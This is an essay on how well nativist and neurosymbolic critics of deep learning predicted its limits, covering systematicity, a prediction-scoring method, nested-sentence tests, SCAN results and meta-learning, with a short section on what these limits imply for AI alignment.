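# The track record of nativist and neurosymbolic critics of deep learning, and what it implies for AI alignment

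## Who are the structure-first critics, and what did they say was missing?

Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the networks' outputs fit a body of data. It underlies image recognition, machine translation and large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and are then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Since the 1980s, a loose group of psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists has argued that learning from data, by itself, leaves out something that minds need. Some of them are nativists, who hold that a mind needs substantial innate, domain-specific knowledge or mechanisms to learn what humans learn. Others favour neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, logic or programs. Both are structure-first critics because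 they believe designers must build such structure in before learning can succeed.

Their predictions matter for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend and in line with human values. If networks cannot learn certain concepts or rules from data, more training will not align them. But if networks can learn these, then one of the main reasons for thinking that alignment must fail because of how networks work is wrong.

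### Learning from examples and building things in

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). To train a network to read handwritten digits, a programmer gives the network an image of a 7 and compares its output with the correct label. Backpropagation then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and the program slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers it. After many examples, the network labels new digits correctly, though nobody has written rules for what a 7 looks like.

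People can also learn in a different way, from a verbal definition. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and the most persistent of the critics, illustrated this in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) with an invented word, "schmister", which he defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21. Anyone who hears this once can work out whether a friend has a schmister, or whether their own parents still do. The person who has the schmister is a variable, like x in an equation, and Marcus held that people grasp the definition because they can represent relationships between variables. When he wrote, deep learning had no mechanism for learning abstractions from verbal definitions.

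Building structure in means supplying something of this sort in advance. Most deep networks of the time already had one such structure, convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so once it has learned to detect a circle in the top left corner, it can also detect one in the bottom right, even if no training image had a circle there. Its designers build in the assumption that objects keep their identity when they move, so the network doesn't have to learn it.

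Nobody in the dispute defends a literally blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote cognition as a function, f(a, r, k, e), of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that the first term cannot be zero, because every learner has to make some assumptions to generalise at all. The disagreement is over how large the first three terms must be, and whether they have to include anything as specific as objects, causes or grammar.

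### From the past tense to *Rebooting AI*

The modern dispute began in 1986, when the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that turned English verb stems into past tenses, regular and irregular, without containing any explicit rule. They concluded that children need not learn rules either. Their approach was called connectionism, and in 1988 the journal *Cognition* published three long attacks on it in a single issue.

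In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and explained it by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. In a connectionist network, as they described it, the node for one thought has no parts and no structural relation to the node for the other. A network could therefore have either thought without the other, but minds with arbitrary gaps of that kind do not seem to exist.

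They conceded that an engineer could make a network handle both sentences by adding the second node whenever the first went in, but argued that nothing in the architecture would require this. They also accepted that networks could be the hardware on which a symbol system runs. This makes their position harder to refute than it looks, since a defender can always suggest that a successful network has come to implement symbols.

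Another of the three attacks, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), was more empirical. It examined the past-tense model and found that it could not represent certain words, could learn rules found in no human language, and failed to master the past tense. Given "mail", the model produced "membled". Pinker and Prince argued that it failed because it learned correlations between patterns of sound, while the regular "-ed" rule applies to a verb whatever it sounds like. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) called theirs the most influential of the critiques.

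Pinker and Prince asked how children learn the past tense, but people immediately read them as saying that networks cannot learn it. *Pinker & Prince Reply (long version)*, a message they sent to an internet newsgroup in September 1988, answers one such reader. It says they never claimed that such networks "cannot learn the past tense rule, or anything else, in principle", and it allows that some networks might well learn it. A later network that forms past tenses perfectly would still leave open how children do it, which matters when deciding whether to count these papers as failed predictions about AI.

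In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, the function f(x) = x, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks correctly copied some even numbers they had not been trained on, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network would answer 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training had never required the last output to be 1, and the network turned 1111 into 1110. Adding more units or layers did not help. In Marcus's terms, the networks could interpolate among their training examples but could not extrapolate beyond them. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he used such results, along with a study in which seven-month-old infants learned abstract, language-like patterns within two minutes, to argue for operations over variables, structured representations, and a distinction between a kind and its individual members.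 He also conjectured that the recurrent networks of the day would have trouble extending nested sentence structure to unfamiliar sentences, which other researchers later tested.

These were tiny networks. After 2012, when a deep convolutional network nearly halved the error rate on the hardest image-recognition benchmark, the critics had to contend with much more capable ones. Lake, Ullman and colleagues responded in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) with a friendlier list of missing ingredients. They noted that infants have some "start-up software": an intuitive physics, in which objects are solid and persist over time, and an intuitive psychology, in which other people have goals and beliefs. Older learners build causal models that explain what they see, put new ideas together from old parts, and get better at learning. But Lake and colleagues belong only partly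 to the structure-first group, because they declined to say whether the start-up software is innate or learned very early, and they expected that future networks might acquire some of the needed structure from experience with related tasks.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, based his critique on innate animal behaviour. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without being taught. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, concluded that most animal behaviour comes from wiring laid down by the genome and that scaling up existing networks alone seemed unlikely to match even a mouse. But the genome cannot list the wiring connection by connection. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and specifying the target of each connection takes about 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in all. The genome holds about a gigabyte, which is too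 little by a factor of roughly half a million. It must therefore encode compact rules for wiring a brain, and Zador suggested that AI researchers look for similar rules, though he did not call for adding symbols.

But Zador also observed that evolution extracts regularities from the world much as learning does, only over generations, so training an artificial network might serve as both. If so, a network's need for large amounts of data does not prove that someone must design its innate knowledge by hand. Marcus had already rejected this argument as relabelling, because a definition of learning broad enough to include evolution would include everything. His objection does not settle whether training can arrive at the structure that evolution did, which seems more important than whether evolution counts as learning.

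Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI* in 2019. They had earlier collected questions that people can answer without special training, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, or whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. The book's subtitle, *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, shifted the emphasis from what machines can do to whether people can rely on them. Marcus evidently saw his work as one continuous argument, since his readings for *Debate: Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus*, a public exchange with a pioneer of deep learning, ran from the infant study through *The Algebraic Mind* to a chapter of *Rebooting AI*.

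### The ten challenges of 2018

The fullest list of complaints is the one in Marcus's 2018 appraisal.

| | Challenge for deep learning | Marcus's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data hungry | People learn "schmister" from one definition; networks worked best with thousands to billions of examples |
| 2 | Shallow, with limited transfer | A system trained on the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle up or down |
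| 3 | No natural way to handle hierarchy | Most language models treated a sentence as a mere sequence of words |
| 4 | Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" against "John promised to leave Mary" |
| 5 | Not transparent enough | Millions or billions of parameters, none with a readable label |
| 6 | Poorly integrated with prior knowledge | A network learned from pixels how block towers fall, without Newton's laws |
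| 7 | Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary grow together, but neither causes the other |
| 8 | Presumes a largely stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season |
| 9 | Good approximation, but answers not fully trustworthy | Networks took lightly defaced stop signs for speed-limit signs |
| 10 | Difficult to engineer with | Success in one setting gives no guarantee in another |

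Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far"; the exception is the eighth, on the stable world. Read strictly, most of the list describes the state of the art at the time, so later progress could make it out of date without proving Marcus wrong. Marcus sometimes made bolder claims in the text under the headings. He wrote that problems of common sense "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for", and he thought the field needed other kinds of solution because networks had no general way to generalise beyond their training examples.

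Marcus also conceded that with infinite data and infinite computing power, "there might be little need for any other technique". His case rests on data being finite, but he never said how much would be enough. This omission matters because companies can multiply their data and computation, and his argument gives no way to tell whether a thousandfold increase should make a difference.

### Who wanted what

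The critics agree that deep learning is missing something, but they agree less on what it is. Nativists about language, above all Noam Chomsky and Pinker, hold that children could not acquire grammar as they do without inborn mechanisms for it, including mechanisms for the tree-like structure of sentences. This claim is about humans, and it doesn't directly establish whether a system trained on far more words than any child will ever hear needs such mechanisms too.

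The advocates of hybrid systems, who include Marcus as well as the nativists' camp he also belongs to, make a claim about engineering. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches, and he admitted that symbolic systems had often proved brittle on their own. He proposed combining the two, with networks for perception and symbols for inference and abstraction.

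Marcus's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that its makers at DeepMind said had started *tabula rasa*. He pointed out that they had built in the rules of the game, convolution, and a procedure for searching through trees of possible moves. This is hard to dispute. He also inferred that this machinery accounted for part of the program's strength, reasoning that DeepMind's earlier, less structured Atari player could not have matched it at Go. But nobody had reported testing that, so he was guessing. He called the positive half of his argument the weaker one.

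Causal modellers say that deep learning lacks a representation of what causes what. Judea Pearl, the best known of them, made this criticism in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). A 2019 review of his *The Book of Why* explains that causal models are used to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals, such as how probable an outcome would have been if someone had set a variable to a different value. These models need not be innate. Pearl has focused on computing effects from a given causal graph, while other researchers try to infer the graph from data.

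In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and argued that a fair test must control for what a system already knows. He adopted a theory from developmental psychology that humans start with four systems of core knowledge: objects and elementary physics, agents with goals, small numbers and elementary arithmetic, and basic geometry. He wrote that general AI systems should "hard-code as fundamental priors these core knowledge principles", but acknowledged that psychologists had not established the exact set.

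The critics did not agree on what was missing. Elizabeth Spelke, the psychologist behind the theory of core knowledge, counted at least six systems. Marcus proposed ten innate elements, then noticed that he had left out time. Pinker's much longer list for humans included fear, kinship and a sense of justice. Marcus knew of no systematic attempt to find out which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many problems. "Add structure" could mean several different remedies, and evidence for one of them, such as tree search in Go, does little to support the others.

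Yann LeCun is a borderline case. He developed convolution, and Marcus liked to quote his 1989 remark that generalisation improves as built-in knowledge increases. But at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* in October 2017, LeCun told the moderator that none of Marcus's ten elements had to be innate. Four months later he was at Stanford to discuss which priors designers should build into networks, so he clearly thought the question was worth discussing. Stanford AI Lab's *Deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018) describes that discussion. In November 2018, in an exchange covered by The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*, he wrote that something was obviously missing on the way to general intelligence and that deep learning would be part of the solution.

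LeCun has since become a prominent critic of LLMs. In a later press interview, *AI critic Gary Marcus*, Marcus said that he and LeCun mainly agreed that "scaling alone is not enough", and that LeCun would still like everything to be learned. Marcus is an opponent of LeCun, but his summary fits what LeCun said in 2017. LeCun objects to a particular architecture and wants to replace it with a better learner. A failure of LLMs might therefore support his view without supporting the case for innate symbols.

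### How the complaints become worries about alignment

Alignment was not the main subject of these works, and in 2018 Marcus thought that apocalyptic fears about AI still belonged to science fiction. But the complaints become alignment worries once a system acts on people's behalf. A system can hardly aim at justice without a concept of justice, and Marcus doubted that the representations inside deep networks naturally extend to such concepts. His Breakout example suggests how this gap might stay hidden. Observers thought the program had realized that it should tunnel through the wall, but according to Marcus it had learned only what to do in particular, heavily practised situations. A system trained to avoid harm might likewise have learned little beyond what harm looks like in its training examples. The intuitive psychology that Lake and colleagues found missing also matters, because a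 system that cannot tell what people are trying to achieve will misread their requests.

Developers can trust a system never to spend a client's money without permission only if that rule holds for every client and every sum, just as "schmister" applies to every sister of the right age. A network that only interpolates may obey in all the cases they check and break the rule in the first unfamiliar one, as the copying network did when it answered 14 for 15. A system that confuses correlation with causation also cannot foresee which of its own actions would do damage. The defaced stop signs suggest that someone could cause a failure deliberately.

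The remaining option is to inspect the system itself. A supervisor who suspects that a conventional program contains a bad rule can find the line and read it. Marcus wrote that developers can identify a parameter in a deep network only by its position, so there may be no such line to find. He was less sure of this worry than of the others. He thought it was unclear how much opacity matters in the long run, and that it might not matter if systems turned out to be robust and self-contained enough.

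## How can a claim about what a method cannot do be scored?

One success refutes the claim that no neural network can do some task, but no number of failures can prove it, since the next network might succeed. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog post about an early critic of AI, made this point by saying that "never" is testable but "ever" isn't. Critics also tend to mix such claims with descriptions of current systems and proposals for better ones, and scoring them fairly requires separating the three.

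### The precedent of Hubert Dreyfus

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in "Alchemy and AI", a paper for the RAND Corporation. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) assessed the paper in detail as one of five famous predictions and found much of it "astoundingly prescient". Dreyfus expected the optimism of 1965 to fade and decent chess programs to be a long way off, and he saw that ambiguity in language and the importance of context would cause serious trouble. He was often right for the right reasons, although he had no background in AI.

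But Dreyfus also wrote that researchers could at that time do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run they would have to think of "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess and translate most passages understandably. Dreyfus had not foreseen that researchers would find new methods. He later said he had never called AI's achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues disregarded this because the 1965 article strongly suggests he thought progress was limited.

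It makes more sense to score each claim than to decide which critic to trust. A single grade for Dreyfus would be misleading, because he described the programs of his day well but was wrong about what digital computers could not do, and chess and translation did not need the non-digital machines he recommended. His credentials would not have helped anyone tell in advance which of his claims were right. The experts who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, thought a summer's work could bring a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction, and they were badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues looked at 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's.

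### Six steps and five verdicts

Even a very philosophical argument may contain a testable claim. J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a mathematical statement that is true but that a formal system cannot prove. This puts no limit on what a machine can do in practice, so no performance could refute it. Armstrong and colleagues extracted a weaker, testable prediction from it, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. They warned that people who do this are tempted to overstate an opponent's claim and understate an ally's. The following procedure is meant to make both harder.

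1. Find the original wording and its date. Authors' later explanations don't count, because people misremember their own predictions as better than they were.
2. Note the qualifiers, such as "thus far", "current" or "likely".
3. Class the claim. A limit claim is that a method cannot do a thing at all, or cannot without added structure. A reliability claim is that it may do the thing sometimes but not dependably. A remedy claim is that a named kind of structure will cure the failure. If one sentence makes two of these claims, split it.
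4. Fix what would have counted against the claim when its author made it, before looking at later results. This includes deciding whether a network that runs outside software has received added structure.
5. Find the best later test. One clear success can refute a limit claim. A reliability claim needs an error rate over many varied cases, and a remedy claim needs a comparison of similar systems with and without the remedy.
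6. Give one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Failed | The result that would have counted against the claim has occurred |
| Held | The claim described existing systems correctly, or it looked ahead and capable systems have so far failed a fair test |
| Held in a weaker form | The claim failed as worded, but a narrower version survives |
| Open | The date has not come, or nobody has run a good enough test |
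| Untestable as worded | No result would clearly have counted against it |

A claim scored "held in a weaker form" should earn less credit than one scored "held". A weaker claim is more likely to be true, but it rules out fewer outcomes, so it is less useful to anyone relying on it.

### A worked example: hierarchical structure

In January 2018 Marcus wrote, "Deep learning thus far has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure". His example was a sentence about a teenager's record-setting round-the-world flight, which also mentions, between its subject and its verb, an earlier Atlantic crossing. The sentence contains the words "the Atlantic set a record", but the teenager set the record. To understand the sentence, a reader has to see that "who previously crossed the Atlantic" is a clause inside a larger clause.

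"Thus far" and "natural" both qualify the claim. Marcus went on to write about "most current" language models and to limit his statement of the core problem with "at least at present". But he also called the proxies that networks relied on, such as a word's position in the sentence, "ultimately inadequate", and he thought similar issues were likely to emerge in planning and motor control. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a discussion of his paper, dropped his qualifiers and stated flatly that neural networks "can not detect such structures".

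The heading is a limit claim about the networks of the time, but Marcus's main evidence supports something closer to a reliability claim. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and found that they generalised well when the test resembled the training data but failed badly when they had to recombine familiar parts systematically. Marcus's call to supplement deep learning with other techniques is a remedy claim. *Solutions to problems with deep learning* (2018) repeated his heading and proposed a specific remedy, a system that represents hierarchies by aligning sequences, a technique adapted from bioinformatics. Scoring that remedy would require comparing the system with an ordinary network on the same sentences.

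A reasonable test of the limit claim, as of January 2018, is whether a network without built-in syntax trees can pick the right verb form in unfamiliar nested sentences about as often as people do. Success would count against the claim. The noun nearest the verb is often not its subject, so matching adjacent words won't work. One test sentence in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) is "some players that the neighbors that a mom calls find rest". The mom calls the neighbours, the neighbours find the players, and the players rest. The same set of sentences varies the number of misleading nouns and the number of filler adverbs separately, which helps to distinguish trouble with nesting from trouble with the distance between subject and verb.

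*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a suitable test. Earlier researchers had tested transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, on nested sentences without showing them how the task worked. A later experimenter put two or eight example sentences in the prompt, without adding a syntax tree or changing the network's weights. The larger of the two models he tested outperformed people on almost all the nested structures, and both models improved significantly with eight examples.

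Deep nesting may still cause errors. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that models that had learned an artificial grammar almost perfectly, by the usual statistical measure, had more trouble with extra depth than with extra length. It also describes an informal test in which GPT-5.1 Instant correctly solved a long chain of shallow arithmetic operations but had trouble with a shorter expression nested seven levels deep. That was a single trial of a model that newer ones have since overtaken, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

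The verdict depends on how one reads the sentence:

- As a report on the networks of 2018, it held. Lake and Baroni's results support it.
- As a forecast that networks would need built-in trees to handle nested sentences, it failed. Transformers still receive each word's position as part of their input, and this supposedly inadequate proxy was enough for them to learn nested agreement.
- As a forecast that networks would remain unreliable on deeply nested material, it held in a weaker form, though the evidence is thin.
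- As a claim about what is "natural", it is untestable as worded. A defender can point out, with *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025), that most mainstream models still process sentences strictly in sequence. An opponent can reply with *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026), which proves that ordinary training can exploit hierarchical structure when the data have enough detailed labels. Marcus never said what would make a method natural.

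Because Marcus wrote "thus far", his sentence should be scored as a report on the networks of the time, and as a report it held. But anyone who quotes it today as a reason to expect trouble from future networks is treating it as a forecast, and it was wrong about how later networks would handle nested sentences.

### Why there is seldom a number

If a critic states a probability, the claim can be scored more precisely than with a verbal verdict. The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a critic in 2018 had given a probability of 0.9 that no network without built-in trees would match people on nested sentences by the end of 2025. The critic would score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if none did and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if one did. Someone who said 0.5 would score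 0.25 either way.

Averaging scores over many forecasts penalises overconfidence. A forecaster who says 0.9 ten times and is right six times averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 0.5 every time.

Most of the critics gave neither probabilities nor dates, so a scorer would have to invent them. Holden Karnofsky gives an example of the danger in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* to be accurate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as 90–95% confident and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Assuming a probability of 0.9 for each forecast would give them a terrible average Brier score of 0.45, while assuming 0.5 would give 0.25 for the same hits and misses, which is the score of an uninformative forecaster.

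Karnofsky commissioned a different kind of exercise from Arb Research, a small consultancy. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the non-fiction by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and extracted every prediction about technology it could find. Scorers marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

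| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, ignoring ambiguous | Same share for difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

The difficulty ratings are the most useful part for judging critics. Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right, and Karnofsky thought many of his successes were obvious, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel. It is easy to say that something won't happen when nobody expects it to. Marcus deserves more credit for correctly doubting something the field confidently expected in 2018 than for a correct doubt that most researchers shared. The ratings are still guesses, made decades later, about what was obvious at the time.

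### How a track record gets distorted

The easiest way to distort a record is to choose the most quotable claims. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computing, commissioned reviews that marked him right on 102 of 108 predictions in one count and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge statements in random order. Of the 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false"; in 11%, the volunteer could not classify the statement. The software engineer Dan Luu later checked a list for which an admirer of Kurzweil had reported 86% accuracy, and scored it at 7%. These gaps are remarkable even allowing for the different lists and Luu's strict marking.

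Luu pointed out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions can advertise the 20 that came true. An opponent can just as easily collect 20 embarrassing ones. Scoring a complete list, such as Marcus's ten challenges, is safer, as is scoring a large random sample of exact wordings, which one reader requested in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*. A machine-scored set of 2,218 of Marcus's claims is now a step towards this kind of scoring.

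People can also change a prediction after making it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famines in the 1970s and then, according to Luu, changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this harder for himself. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, most with dates, and promised to review them every year until 2050 without editing the original. He marked events "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) complained that companies kept changing the definition of a self-driving car, so that a "driverless" taxi could have a human overseeing it remotely.

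In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been slightly too optimistic overall. He took credit for predicting that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already in print, but admitted that he had no idea it would be LLMs and had once thought it might be neurosymbolic AI. He had expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and marked that prediction as too optimistic.

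Brooks has changed his definitions too. He added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he doubted but, in his view, are not what companies had promised. This lets him claim accuracy where another scorer might mark an error. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from the summer of 2026, he also loosened a definition against his own interest. He decided to count taxis with remote human helpers as driverless when scoring his prediction that driverless services would not reach 50 big US cities before 2028, and he still expected to be right. He explained both changes, so readers can rescore him. He also acknowledged a weakness in his "no earlier than" format. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he will be able to mark them "not wrong" even if nobody has gone.

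Test questions can also leak into training data. When a critic publishes a question that defeats current systems, other people copy it and discuss the answer online. A later model may learn the answer from those pages without being able to do the task. Marcus's pair of sentences about John's promise to Mary has been public since 2018, so a correct answer today is weak evidence of ability. Testers can write new questions, keep them private, or generate fresh sentences from a template with different nouns and verbs. If a model does equally well on these, memorised answers cannot explain its success, and a critic who still blames leakage has changed the standard after the model met it.

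Finally, repetition can make one claim look like many. Marcus traced his point about hierarchy to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper and his own 2001 book, and others repeated it after 2018. If a critic makes ten distinct claims, and states the only correct one fifty times and the others once each, counting statements gives 50 right out of 59, or 85%, although only one claim in ten was right. Repeating a wrong claim fifty times would be equally misleading in the other direction. A restatement should get a separate entry only if it adds a new date or applies the claim to a new kind of system, as Marcus did when he extended a conjecture about the small recurrent networks of 2001 to the much larger networks of 2018.

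## Could networks without built-in grammar learn rules?

Handling nested sentences is one part of systematic generalisation, the broader ability to apply a learned rule correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made the best-known argument that neural networks lack this ability. Even if they were wrong about what networks can do in principle, they could still be right that most networks would do it badly in practice.

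### The systematicity argument and its replies

Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions.
3. Representations in a connectionist network do not have parts in this sense.
4. So the architecture of the mind is not a connectionist network.

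To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller can memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that it's raining, but native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also prepared to bet that animals' minds are systematic. They thought it would be odd if you could teach an animal to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

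In the third step, they considered the obvious repair of giving the network separate units for John-as-lover and Mary-as-loved. But then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" switches on the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific units would fix this, but the network would need about as many units as the language has sentences. They concluded that one apparently cannot have "both a combinatorial representational system and a Connectionist architecture at the cognitive level".

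Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that this argument proves too much. Everyone in the dispute agreed that a network can implement a Turing machine, a general-purpose symbol-manipulating computer, and that such a network would have structured representations. The argument makes no exception for that network, so its third step can't be true of all networks. Chalmers compared the argument to a proof that life cannot arise on any planet, whose author responds to the counterexample of Earth by saying she has shown that life cannot arise anywhere else.

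Chalmers traced the mistake to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, in which each concept has its own unit. They had said that nothing relevant would change if a concept were a pattern spread over many units. Chalmers thought the difference was crucial, because a pattern can vary with the concept's position in a sentence, while a single unit is fixed. His reply shows that structured representations are possible in a network, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce them.

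Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, had already described one way to build them, the tensor product representation. Suppose a network represents John by the numbers (1, 2) and the girl by (3, 1). Adding the two gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom, so the sum loses the distinction. Smolensky's method also gives each role a vector, say (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the loved. It multiplies each number in a person's vector by each number in the role's vector, which produces a small grid, and then adds the grids:

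- John loves the girl: rows (1, 0), (2, 0) plus rows (0, 3), (0, 1) gives rows (1, 3), (2, 1).
- The girl loves John: rows (3, 0), (1, 0) plus rows (0, 1), (0, 2) gives rows (3, 1), (1, 2).

The grids differ, and the first column of each is the lover's original vector, so later parts of the network can recover who did what. In general, the representation is Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ, where each f is a filler (here a person), each r is a role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. It needs one vector per filler and one per role rather than a unit for every combination, so it avoids the rapid growth in units that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to.

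They had a fallback, though, because they accepted that a network could implement a symbol system. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the 1988 case as a dilemma in which a network that cannot generalise systematically is a poor model of the mind, and one that can has merely implemented symbols. Experiments can test whether networks generalise systematically, but whether a success is "mere implementation" depends on what one counts as a symbol system, and the two sides never settled that in advance. The paper also recounts Robert Hadley's objection, which seems right, that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, because a programmer can write a symbolic system with arbitrary gaps in what it understands.

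### Teaching a network to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a small command language called SCAN to test recurrent networks. Given the command "jump opposite left and walk thrice", for example, a network must output "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk". SCAN has 20,910 commands, each with one correct answer, and a learner who works out what each word does can carry out all of them.

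They trained 180 network designs, usually five times each, with 100,000 trials per run. The experiments differed in which commands the networks saw in training.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Errors by the best design |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 0.2% |
| All those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 79.2% |
| "Turn left" only on its own, other actions in every combination | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 9.7% |
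| "Jump" only on its own, other actions in every combination | Longer commands containing "jump" | 98.8% |

Strikingly, the networks could not carry out "jump twice", even though about a tenth of their training trials were the bare command "jump" and they had also practised "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice". They did much better with "turn left", apparently because many other commands, such as "walk left", had required left turns within longer sequences.

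The length failures occurred partly because the networks tended to stop too soon. When the experimenters supplied the correct length, the best design's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it still got only 22.8% of the 48-action commands right.

On the random split, one network design reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands. Anyone who ran only that test would have concluded that the network had learned the language.

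*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response by other researchers, argued that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni's own group later criticised the original splits and tested networks on new arrangements of familiar words. The networks did considerably better, but the group still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally. Convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

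Adding structure also helped. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) introduced a network that processes the arrangement of words separately from their meanings, and it did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. If research had stopped in 2019, critics who favored built-in structure would have had a good case that it was the solution.

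### What practice supplied

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni reported that a standard transformer could match people at interpreting new combinations of invented words. People and the network first saw a few of the words paired with sequences of coloured circles, and both then got about four in five answers right. Of the seven models compared, only the transformer trained by meta-learning was both systematic and flexible. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid to make the mistakes people typically make, while the conventionally trained networks were flexible but unsystematic.

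The difference was meta-learning, or learning to learn. Ordinary training fits one function to one set of examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) explains that meta-learning instead gives a network a long series of small problems, each with its own study examples and test questions. The study examples are part of the network's input, so its answer is f(question, study examples), and the same weights must work for every problem. In Lake and Baroni's version, the meanings of the words changed from one problem to the next, so storing the meaning of "dax" in the weights was useless. The strategy that worked on every problem was to work out the meanings from the study examples and recombine them.

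So the training, not the architecture, provided both an incentive to recombine parts and extensive practice in doing so. Griffiths and colleagues note that new architectures alone had not solved the problem, and that even perfectly systematic training data do not by themselves produce systematic generalisation.

The researchers wrote the grammars that generated the practice problems, so critics can fairly say that the rules came in through the data. This limits what the experiment shows about learning from unplanned experience. But the structure-first critics wanted rules or variables built into the network's architecture, and this network had none beyond what an ordinary transformer has.

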